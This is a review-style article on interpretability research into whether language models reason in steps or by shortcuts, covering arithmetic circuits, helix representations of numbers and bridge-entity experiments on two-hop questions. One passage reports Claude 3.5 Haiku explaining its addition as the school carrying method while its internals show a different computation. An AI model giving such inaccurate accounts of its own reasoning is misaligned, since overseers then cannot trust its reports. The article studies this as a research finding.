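# Shortcuts and internal steps in language models' multi-step reasoning

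## How language models do arithmetic with many small rules

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Such models can also answer questions that seem to need several steps of reasoning, such as completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", or solving a school problem about the price of apples. The model may work out an intermediate result and then use it, or it may take a shortcut, meaning any way of reaching the right answer that skips the steps the question seems to require. A right answer does not show which of these happened, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, try to find out by looking inside the network while it computes.

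Researchers have made the most progress in explaining how language models reason by studying simple arithmetic. Each sum has exactly one right answer, researchers can generate thousands of them, and they can compare the network with a known correct procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that several models do arithmetic with a large collection of small rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general procedure or a store of remembered sums. That finding raised the wider question of whether longer reasoning has the same structure.

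### From tokens to an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has one token for each whole number up to about 1,000, while some other models split numbers into digits. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama3-8B has 32 layers.

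Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector at the equals sign in "226 − 68 =" can contain information about both numbers. The MLP then processes each position separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a stored pattern and produces a number, its activation, which is high when the match is good. The neuron then outputs a fixed vector scaled by its activation.

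Both parts add what they produce to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the rule as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ the output of attention in that layer and mᵢ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the likeliest continuation. Since the layers add to one shared vector, a hundred neurons can each raise the logit of the same token slightly and together make it win.

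A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one new token. Latent reasoning happens inside the network, with no written steps before the answer. Within a single pass, an intermediate result is useful only if it forms early enough for later layers to work on it. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning as text before its answer. Each written token becomes input for later passes, which can then use the earlier steps.

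Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared immediate answers with written-out steps on additions of up to six digits, using three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Writing out the steps raised the last stage's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, but the two earlier stages showed no statistically significant gain. Dalton then gave each stage the chains of thought written by the others, and all three stages were most accurate with those from the last stage. Part of the benefit therefore came from the text itself. Nikankin and colleagues studied only immediate answers, so their result applies only to latent reasoning.

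### Reading a model's state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a model's internal state. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for every layer and token position of Llama3-8B to pick the answer to a sum from 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the answer forms in the second half of the network.

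Two other methods turn an internal state into words. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the network and applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer, which shows the tokens that score highest at that point. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a forward pass on another prompt, worded so that the model's continuation describes what the vector contains.

These methods detect information that the rest of the network may not use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on one input, store part of its internal state, and then substitute that part into a run on a second input. If the output shifts accordingly, the replaced part matters. Ablation, a cruder method, removes a component's contribution by setting the component to zero or to its average value.

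Dalton found that probes could read from Olmo-3's activations whether a column of a sum received a carry. Dalton then tried three ways of flipping that carry inside the model, using pairs of sums chosen so that only one digit of the answer should change. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found did not work. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the full predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 test pairs for the earliest training stage and 12.5% for the last. Patching whole activations never produced it. These failures do not prove that the model doesn't use the carry information, since, as Dalton grants, it may be spread out in a form that the interventions missed. But the probes alone would have suggested a textbook carrying step, and the interventions gave no evidence of one.

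### The rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues examined four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which has about 6 billion parameters. None had received extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt had two numbers, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, and the researchers kept only prompts the model completed correctly. Their running example is "226 − 68 =", with the answer 158.

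The researchers first looked for the circuit, the small set of components that computes the answer. While the model ran on 226 − 68, they replaced one component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how much the probability of 158 fell and how much the probability of the unrelated prompt's answer rose. Few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) had much effect, and each of those copied one operand or the operator to the final position. The MLPs in the middle and late layers then raised the logit of the right answer.

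To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to average values and computed its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing))

Here NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means the model with every component set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. In the middle and late MLPs of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operator are unique to it.

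To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands, and many of the plots showed simple shapes. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The logit lens showed that the vector it writes raises the logits of numbers in that same range, so on 226 − 68 it favours 158, but also 157 and 171. Other neurons respond when the first operand is even, when an operand falls in a certain interval, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division, or when the digits fit a pattern. Each is a heuristic, here meaning a simple internal rule that responds to a pattern in the input and favours certain answers. No single rule picks out 158, but many rules each raise its logit slightly, and together these increases add up to more than those for any other number.

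Some neurons respond to a single operand and write information for later layers instead of promoting results directly. Nikankin and colleagues call these indirect heuristics. So even in this account, some steps happen in sequence, although the contributions to the final score are unordered.

An automatic procedure then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a given rule should cover, and counted an overlap above 0.6 as a match. It matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The 0.6 threshold is generous, because a neuron can meet it and still fire for prompts outside its rule or fail to fire for prompts inside it. People identified the types of rule by looking at plots, which the researchers name as a source of bias.

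Removing neurons gives stronger evidence than plots alone. The researchers switched off all the neurons of one rule type and tested the model on 100 prompts that fitted the rule and 100 that did not. On the fitting prompts, accuracy started at 95% and fell by 29% on average. It usually fell less on the others. The model still got most sums right, since several unrelated rules support each answer. In another experiment, the researchers worked out which rules should apply to each prompt and removed the best-matching neurons for all of those rules. Accuracy then dropped much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The rule labels therefore predicted which neurons a particular sum depends on.

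Wrong answers fit the account less well. In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, the opposite of what one would expect if errors came from too few rules applying. However, the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the incorrect prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training and found that the rules accumulated gradually. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage they checked, so the rules had apparently not replaced an earlier, more general method.

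### Two paths to 95 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million artificial neurons, called features, imitate the MLPs. Each feature tends to represent one recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features drive which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

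Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses two parallel paths to compute 36 + 59. One path estimates the approximate size of the sum. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. The other path works with last digits. It contains a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and leads to a sum ending in 5. They liken such features to entries in a lookup table, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

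The same lookup feature is also active in text that isn't written as an addition problem. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995 partly by adding the volume number to a founding year. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9 + 9. This intervention supports the last-digit path more directly than the traced graph, which describes the replacement model and only approximates the real one. The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as selected successes.

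When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again within this exchange and found the same features as before, so the model had not used the method it described. It had described the method taught in school, which it knows from its training text. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence about its latent reasoning. It is equally hard to infer from latent shortcuts what a model does when it writes out the steps before answering.

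When the model answers "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 have two effects. They push the model towards saying "9" immediately, and they also feed circuits that use 9 as an intermediate step in computing 27. The model thus uses its small rules for adding single digits as parts of a longer, ordered computation.

### Addition as rotation

On a rival account, models do use an algorithm for addition, though not one taught in schools. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These are nearly the same models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how the models represent a number, then what the neurons do with that representation.

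Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vectors for numbers in the language models they studied trace out circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight-line component that grows with the number. Each circle works like a clock face. On a face with ten hours, 36 sits at hour 6, and adding 59 moves the hand forward nine hours, ignoring full turns, to hour 5, the last digit of 95. A face with two hours distinguishes odd from even, and one with a hundred hours separates all the numbers below 100. Stretching a circle along a line gives a helix. The vector for a number a is approximately a linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the four periods T.

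They tested this description by patching. In runs on a different sum, they replaced the model's vector for the first number with the vector from the original sum, which raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Inserting only the helix fitted to that vector raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with as many terms managed 3.09. In GPT-J they could also follow the stages of the computation:

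1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at the number's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. Its central stage, which turns two angles into their sum, remains the least certain. This stage should require something like the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate such a computation in the model. They also found that the helix of the sum has less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods.

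### Small rules inside a larger procedure

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how information about a sum develops from layer to layer, classifies the helix as an algorithmic account and the bag of heuristics as a heuristic one, but the experimental findings overlap more than that division implies. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that fires for every tenth sum as a remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads from the period-10 circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values computed from the helix, the model kept about 75% of its original performance. Much of the supposed bag therefore has a regular, periodic structure, but part of it does not. Nikankin and colleagues had said that earlier work on periodic number features captured only part of the mechanism.

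Researchers mainly disagree about whether the neurons apply one procedure to every pair of numbers or a mix of rules that varies from sum to sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence yet for a common procedure. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It also represents the months as a circle, which seems suited to the question, but it does not use that circle to compute the answer.

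Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer left it at 86%. The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to a total that points to the right place on that group's circle. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* uses the example of 6 + 8. On the circle of five, 6 and 8 count as 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the circle of ten, they add to 14, which also counts as 4. Several such remainders together narrow the sum down to 14. The addition still depends on many small contributions, but the same neurons make them for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

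There is also more evidence for the rules themselves. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a core of neurons common to all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a calculation as a word problem or as code but failed on the symbols, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The core neurons clearly carry the result in every format. The test is less informative about why the failed runs went wrong, because the copied activations come mostly from layers where a probe can already read the finished answer.

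All these results come from models that store each number as one token and answer in one token. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models that learn addition from scratch in this format can develop different strategies, depending partly on chance in training, whereas splitting long numbers over several tokens forces circular representations to form. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. Dalton adds that no one has yet found a circuit in a language model that can be manipulated to change a digit and also update the carry correctly. How models add long numbers is therefore still an open question, although the picture for short ones is fairly detailed.

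### Four marks of a bag of heuristics

If models also use a bag of heuristics for longer reasoning, experiments should find four signs of it: many independent contributors, no fixed order, dependence on input patterns, and no intermediate result that later steps need. Arithmetic provides examples of each sign and of where it can mislead.

When several parts of a model contribute independently to an answer, removing one lowers accuracy but does not make it collapse. Nikankin and colleagues switched off a single type of rule, and the model still got most sums right. In a chain of steps, by contrast, losing any step should break the whole chain. The independent parts need not be single neurons. In a question that combines several facts, they could be whole routes to the answer, each of which works without the others.

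The small rules need no fixed order because their contributions are added together, and the total is the same in any order. In a step-by-step procedure, the second step needs the result of the first. Language models' arithmetic is only partly sequential in this sense. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the approximate-size path does not need the result of the last-digit path, but within each path the features for the two operands come before those for the sum. Finding some sequence in the layers is therefore not enough to rule out a bag of heuristics.

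If a model relies on rules that respond to patterns, its errors should cluster where the usual cues point to the wrong answer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports this outside arithmetic proper, in comparisons of quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. If a model converted both lengths to one scale, the true difference between them would guide its preferences. In close comparisons of metric lengths, that difference explained only about 2% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, while cues about which side has the larger number and which the larger unit explained about 76%. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two cues disagreed and roughly cancelled out. Similarly, rewording a school problem without changing the mathematics should not hurt a model that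 follows the mathematics.

The clearest difference between a bag of small rules and stepwise computation is that the bag doesn't need an intermediate result, but this is also the hardest difference to prove. Reading an intermediate result out of the network is not enough to establish that the network needs it, as the carries in Olmo-3 showed. Researchers have to replace the result with another and see whether the answer changes to match. Llama-3.1-8B relies on an intermediate result for questions about months, even though many small components contribute to its answers. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the internal state for 6 + 8 into a question about some other month, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January.

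## Three views of multi-step reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning works the way short sums do. Much of the disagreement concerns multi-hop questions, which require chaining two or more facts. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two hops, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the hops. A model can take the stepwise route, working out Texas and then using it to find Austin, or the direct route, going from the question to Austin without working out Texas. School mathematics problems raise the same issue, with intermediate quantities in place of bridge entities.

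Some researchers think that models mostly take shortcuts, some that they mostly compute the steps in order, and some that they do both.

### The shortcut view

The argument that models use shortcuts starts from training, which adjusts a model to predict the next token more accurately, whatever computation produced the prediction. If a simple rule finds the right token nearly as often as a step-by-step procedure, training does little to favor the procedure. A longer chain of steps also needs more layers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies the number of layers as the main limit on latent reasoning. A direct association between a question and its answer avoids that limit.

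Ordinary text contains many such associations. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer "the United States" without working out the year. The actor's name and the country may have appeared in the same training texts, or the model may guess a country that is often the answer.

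Models can also take shortcuts in arithmetic. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, consider problems such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. A model can find c by combining the signed numbers, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without working out a or b. This shortcut fails when a variable follows a minus sign, as in b = 3 − a. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on problems in which only about a quarter of the steps had this form, so the shortcut usually worked for any one step. They conclude that large commercial models also rely on such shortcuts when they have to answer immediately. They think models can learn to compute step by step, because their small model did so when trained on problems whose equations always came in the order of calculation. They claim that models learn shortcuts instead from more varied text.

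Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, extend the shortcut view to school mathematics problems that models solve in writing. They define logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal; the novelty separates it from repeating or imitating earlier solutions. They hypothesise that a model searches for the closest problems and solution steps in its training data and reproduces them. They grant that the match can be fairly abstract, so the model does more than memorise words.

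Mirzadeh and colleagues test this hypothesis with changes that should not matter to a model that reasons, such as a new name for a character, new numbers of similar size, or an added sentence, called a NoOp clause, that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, the model has to work out how many kiwis Oliver has, and is told that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Two of the models tested subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that they did so because similar remarks in the training data had called for subtraction.

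### The stepwise view

Researchers who think that models compute intermediate results in order argue that there are too many combinations of facts to store. Suppose a model stores 100 facts about each of a million people, places and things, and each fact leads to another item on the list. That makes 100 million single facts, but 10 billion two-hop questions and a trillion three-hop questions. In general, N items with R relations each give N × Rᵏ questions of k hops. Most of the longer chains will never appear in any text, but a model can answer all of these questions if it stores each fact once and can apply one fact to the result of another.

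Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, make a similar argument about school mathematics. They trained a small model on computer-generated problems and counted the possible solution templates, which are solutions with details such as numbers and names removed. Their harder set of problems has at least 90 trillion templates, too many for the model to memorise with its roughly 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The model still solved problems with templates it had not seen in training, including problems that needed more steps than any it was trained on.

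This count rules out a table of remembered solutions but not every shortcut, since stringing numbers together also works on an unlimited supply of new problems. Ye and colleagues therefore also look at what their model leaves out of its solutions. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the shortest solution never mentions E. They argue that a model that almost always writes the shortest solution must work out which quantities it needs before it starts to write.

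For factual questions, the stepwise view takes the form of the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, who dispute the hypothesis, write it as

eᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(eᵢ, rᵢ)

where e₀ is the entity the question starts from, rᵢ is the relation at each hop, and Fᵢ is a computation carried out by some group of layers. In the Dallas question, F₀ takes Dallas and "state containing" and produces Texas. F₁ then takes Texas and "capital of" and produces Austin. Because F₁ needs the output of F₀, Texas has to form in an earlier layer than Austin, and researchers can check whether it does. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to puzzles that never state the relations. The model sees only pairs of starting points and answers, and on this account it first infers the bridge and then uses it.

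Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, propose a similar order for word problems. Finding how much someone earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, for example, involves forming the expression 12 × 50/60 and then calculating the answer, $10. They argue that on simple problems of one or two steps, models determine the operation first and then bring in the numbers, within a single forward pass.

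Cheng and colleagues therefore explain differently why small changes to a problem reduce accuracy. The model may have set up the new version correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake. This can't explain the kiwi problem, where the models did the arithmetic correctly but set up the problem wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues also kept their numbers within a range that models can handle. The explanation is more plausible when a model answers immediately, because calculation is then much harder for it.

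### The mixed view

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, question the assumption that a model treats all questions of the same form alike. They write a two-hop task as y = g(f(x)), where f finds the bridge entity and g finds the answer. The same task can also be written as a single function from x to y, and a model may learn either version. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of the intermediate result in some tasks and none in others. They suggest that models answer directly when training has given them a good representation of the whole relation between x and y, and compute f and then g when it has not.

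The view that models use both shortcuts and stepwise computation would reconcile the arguments for the other two views. Shortcuts would handle familiar combinations with less computation, and stepwise computation would cover the many combinations that training text leaves out.

Liu and colleagues think several routes can contribute to the same answer. In their account, a model recalls many related facts at once, with varying strength, and its deeper layers select the ones relevant to the question. The final answer can appear before the bridge entity does. They compare this early recall to intuition, since it can influence the choice of answer without going through the steps. The sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin would then be the most likely of several paths. Early recall had more influence in the weaker of the two models they tested, and on questions with more hops.

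Earlier studies also point to a mixture. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel to answer the Dallas question. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) describes models that could still answer a multi-hop question after the researchers removed the first-hop knowledge.

The mixed view can fit almost any result, so testing it requires specifying in advance which route will dominate. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the direct route to dominate where adding roughly the same vector to each input's representation leads to the representation of its answer. Liu and colleagues predict that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on longer questions.

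### Right answers, robust answers and how models reach them

Part of the dispute comes from confusing three questions: whether a model's answer is right, whether the model still answers correctly when the problem changes, and what computation produced the answer. Evidence about one question is often weak evidence about the others.

A model can reach a right or wrong answer either through a shortcut or through internal steps. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, accuracy on a task was only weakly related to whether the model showed signs of the intermediate result. The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model knows each single fact but fails the question that combines them. This gap can exist even when models reason in steps. According to the research that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews, models often complete the first step by retrieving the correct bridge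 entity, then fail at the second because they don't use that entity in later layers.

Testing whether a model still answers correctly after researchers change the problem is more informative, but the result depends on which change they choose. A model that just strings the numbers together gets the same total whatever order the equations come in. It will therefore do well when researchers shuffle the equations and badly when they put variables after minus signs. If researchers had only shuffled the equations, the shortcut would have looked like robust reasoning.

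Conversely, a model can compute in steps and still misjudge which information matters. The written solutions to the kiwi problem go through the days in order and use each intermediate result correctly, apart from the needless subtraction. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the stepwise route to work better on new combinations, but they did not test this.

### Why written steps do not settle what happens in one pass

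Once a model has written "Dallas is in Texas", it only has to find the capital of Texas, which is a one-hop question. Success with a chain of thought therefore shows that the model can take each step and choose a sensible next one, but not that it could have chained the steps within a single pass.

Researchers also disagree about why writing out the steps helps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes three explanations. The reasoning may take place in the visible text. It may instead take place mainly in the model's internal states, which have more time to develop while the model writes. Or any extra computation may help, regardless of its form. Higher accuracy with a chain of thought is compatible with all three. To tell them apart, researchers could replace the text with something that uses the same amount of computation. If computation alone matters, accuracy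 should hardly change.

A chain of thought may also help with some parts of a problem more than others. Cheng and colleagues found that it improved accuracy at calculation by 59 percentage points on average, but accuracy at setting up problems with letters in place of numbers by only 7. A large gain in final-answer accuracy can therefore come mostly from better arithmetic.

For the same reason, findings that seem to support the same view may be about different things. Lin and colleagues asked models to answer immediately, while Mirzadeh and colleagues had them write out their steps. Both groups describe a kind of pattern matching, but neither result confirms the other. Ye and colleagues studied a model that writes out its solutions, but the planning they describe happens inside the network before it starts writing.

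### What each view predicts

The table gives each view in its strongest form, although few researchers would defend the shortcut or stepwise view without exceptions. The rows on the bridge entity, parallel routes and novel fact pairs concern latent reasoning. A novel fact pair is two facts that the model can recall separately but that never appeared together in its training data. The rows on planning and irrelevant changes also apply to written solutions.

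| Point of dispute | Shortcut view | Stepwise view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the bridge entity | Replacing Texas with California inside the model leaves the answer at Austin | The same replacement changes the answer to Sacramento | The replacement works on some questions and has little effect where the direct route is strong |
| Parallel routes | Several cues support the answer, and none needs the result of another | One chain leads to the answer, and breaking any step breaks the chain | A direct and a stepwise route can both contribute, so the answer may survive the loss of one |
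| Novel fact pairs | Accuracy is close to guessing | Accuracy is nearly as high as knowledge of the single facts allows | Models can combine some new pairs, but less reliably than familiar ones |
| Planning | The model follows familiar solution patterns without first working out what it needs | The model identifies the quantities it needs before it starts to write | Planning appears where training has favoured it and is missing elsewhere |
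| Irrelevant changes | Accuracy falls, especially when a NoOp clause resembles a cue for some operation | Accuracy holds, apart from slips in arithmetic | Accuracy falls most on problems where the model relies on the direct route |

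## Does the model work out the intermediate fact?

To show that a model reasons in steps from Dallas to Austin, researchers have to find a representation of Texas inside the network and then show that the answer depends on it. The tests for this have improved since 2024. In all the experiments below, the models answered without writing out any steps.

### Testing each hop separately

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) reported an early large-scale test in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ran them on three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

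For the first hop, the researchers took the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens to read the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They called this the entity recall score. Then they changed the prompt so that it no longer described Stevie Wonder, by naming another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). A model that works out who the singer is should have a higher score on the original prompt. By chance, the original would score higher half the time. At the best layer, it scored higher than the prompt with another song in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest. Compared with the prompt with another relation, the figures were 63% and 76%.

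For the second hop, they compared the model's output on the two-hop prompt with its output on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after these two prompts, the consistency score is

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is large when q gives little probability to the tokens that p favours. The researchers then moved the internal state x a tiny distance in the direction that most increases the recall score,

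x̂ = x + α ∇recall(x)

and checked whether consistency rose with α. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, a stronger recall of Stevie Wonder should make the two outputs more alike. This happened in 64% of cases at the best layer of the smallest model and 61% in the largest, again against a chance level of 50%. So the evidence for the first hop was stronger, and it grew with model size, while the evidence for the second hop did not.

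Both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of question. For questions about who leads the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop test succeeded in 82% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

These percentages count only the direction of a change, so a tiny rise in consistency counts as much as a large one. They are also limited evidence of how models reach right answers, because the test doesn't require the model to answer correctly. However, the method examines one layer at a time and only the first token of a name, so Yang and colleagues thought it might underestimate how often the models reason in two hops.

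### Where each hop takes place

A few months later, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers in which each hop happens. They used six open models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, and prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove the easiest shortcuts, they dropped any question a model could still answer with part of it removed, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both single facts.

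Patchscopes could read the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of the correct cases, depending on the model. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared there at about layer 9 on average, and the answer first appeared at the end of the prompt at about layer 13 or 14. The other models showed the same order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a similar sequence from the logit lens, with the bridge entity already strong by layer 5 and the probability of the answer beginning to rise only afterwards.

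The bridge entity forms at one position and the model answers at another, so information has to move between them. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the first position to the second, seven layers at a time, and also looked for the bridge entity in the information that reached the end of the prompt. At least one of their methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correct cases. But blocking attention can't show what information moved, because a model on the direct route would also need the information that the question was about "Imagine" at the end of the prompt.

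In three of the six models, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the prompt in a later layer, on average, than the answer did. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the averages were about layer 35 for the bridge entity and layer 31 for the answer. This order fits less well with the idea that the model completes the first hop and then uses the result for the second. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't establish that the order reversed on any one question, but Liu and colleagues later based their case against the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis on reversals of this kind.

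### Giving the second hop more layers

The bridge entity was often readable even when the model failed. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes found it in 46% of both the correct and the incorrect cases, but about three layers later in the incorrect ones. Biran and colleagues suspected that it appeared too late for the model to use. A model stores its facts in particular layers, so if John Lennon appears only after the layer that could supply his spouse, the model can't complete the second hop.

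The researchers tested this idea with a method called back-patching. They ran the model on a prompt and stored its internal state at one position in a later layer. Then they ran the same prompt again and inserted the stored state at the same position in an earlier layer, so the layers in between could process it a second time. For 32% to 66% of the questions the model had originally got wrong, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

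The repair adds no outside information, so it is good evidence that the models had the facts they needed but lacked an opportunity to use them. The percentages are generous, however, because a question counted as repaired if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs. Nobody could pick the right pair without already knowing the answer, and Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to improve a model. A successful repair also doesn't have to come from the second hop, since more processing could equally help a direct association that was too weak the first time. The researchers expected that other pathways exist.

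Both 2024 studies examined models that are now old, and neither tested whether replacing the bridge entity with a different one would change the answer to match.

### The Dallas graph

Lindsey and colleagues made that replacement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has a 98% probability of completing the Dallas prompt with "Austin". They started from an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and how strongly each drives the others. They removed the weakest features and links, then sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles.

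Some of the features in the "capital" group respond to the idea of a capital in several languages. The features in the "Texas" group respond to various matters connected with the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. Two more groups act mainly on the output: "say a capital" raises the names of capitals in general, and "say Austin" raises one name. One of the "say Austin" features normally responds to landmarks in central Texas. The graph connects the groups as follows:

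- The Dallas features, with some help from those for "state", activate the Texas features.
- The "capital" features activate "say a capital".
- Texas and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", partly through "say Austin".
- Dallas also has a direct link to "say Austin", which bypasses Texas.

The graph contains both a two-step path and a shortcut. Within the two-step path, Texas and "say a capital" form in parallel and then support the same answer, so the path is not a pure chain. The same model similarly uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. Small contributions can add up in the second hop, even though the model has to identify Texas first.

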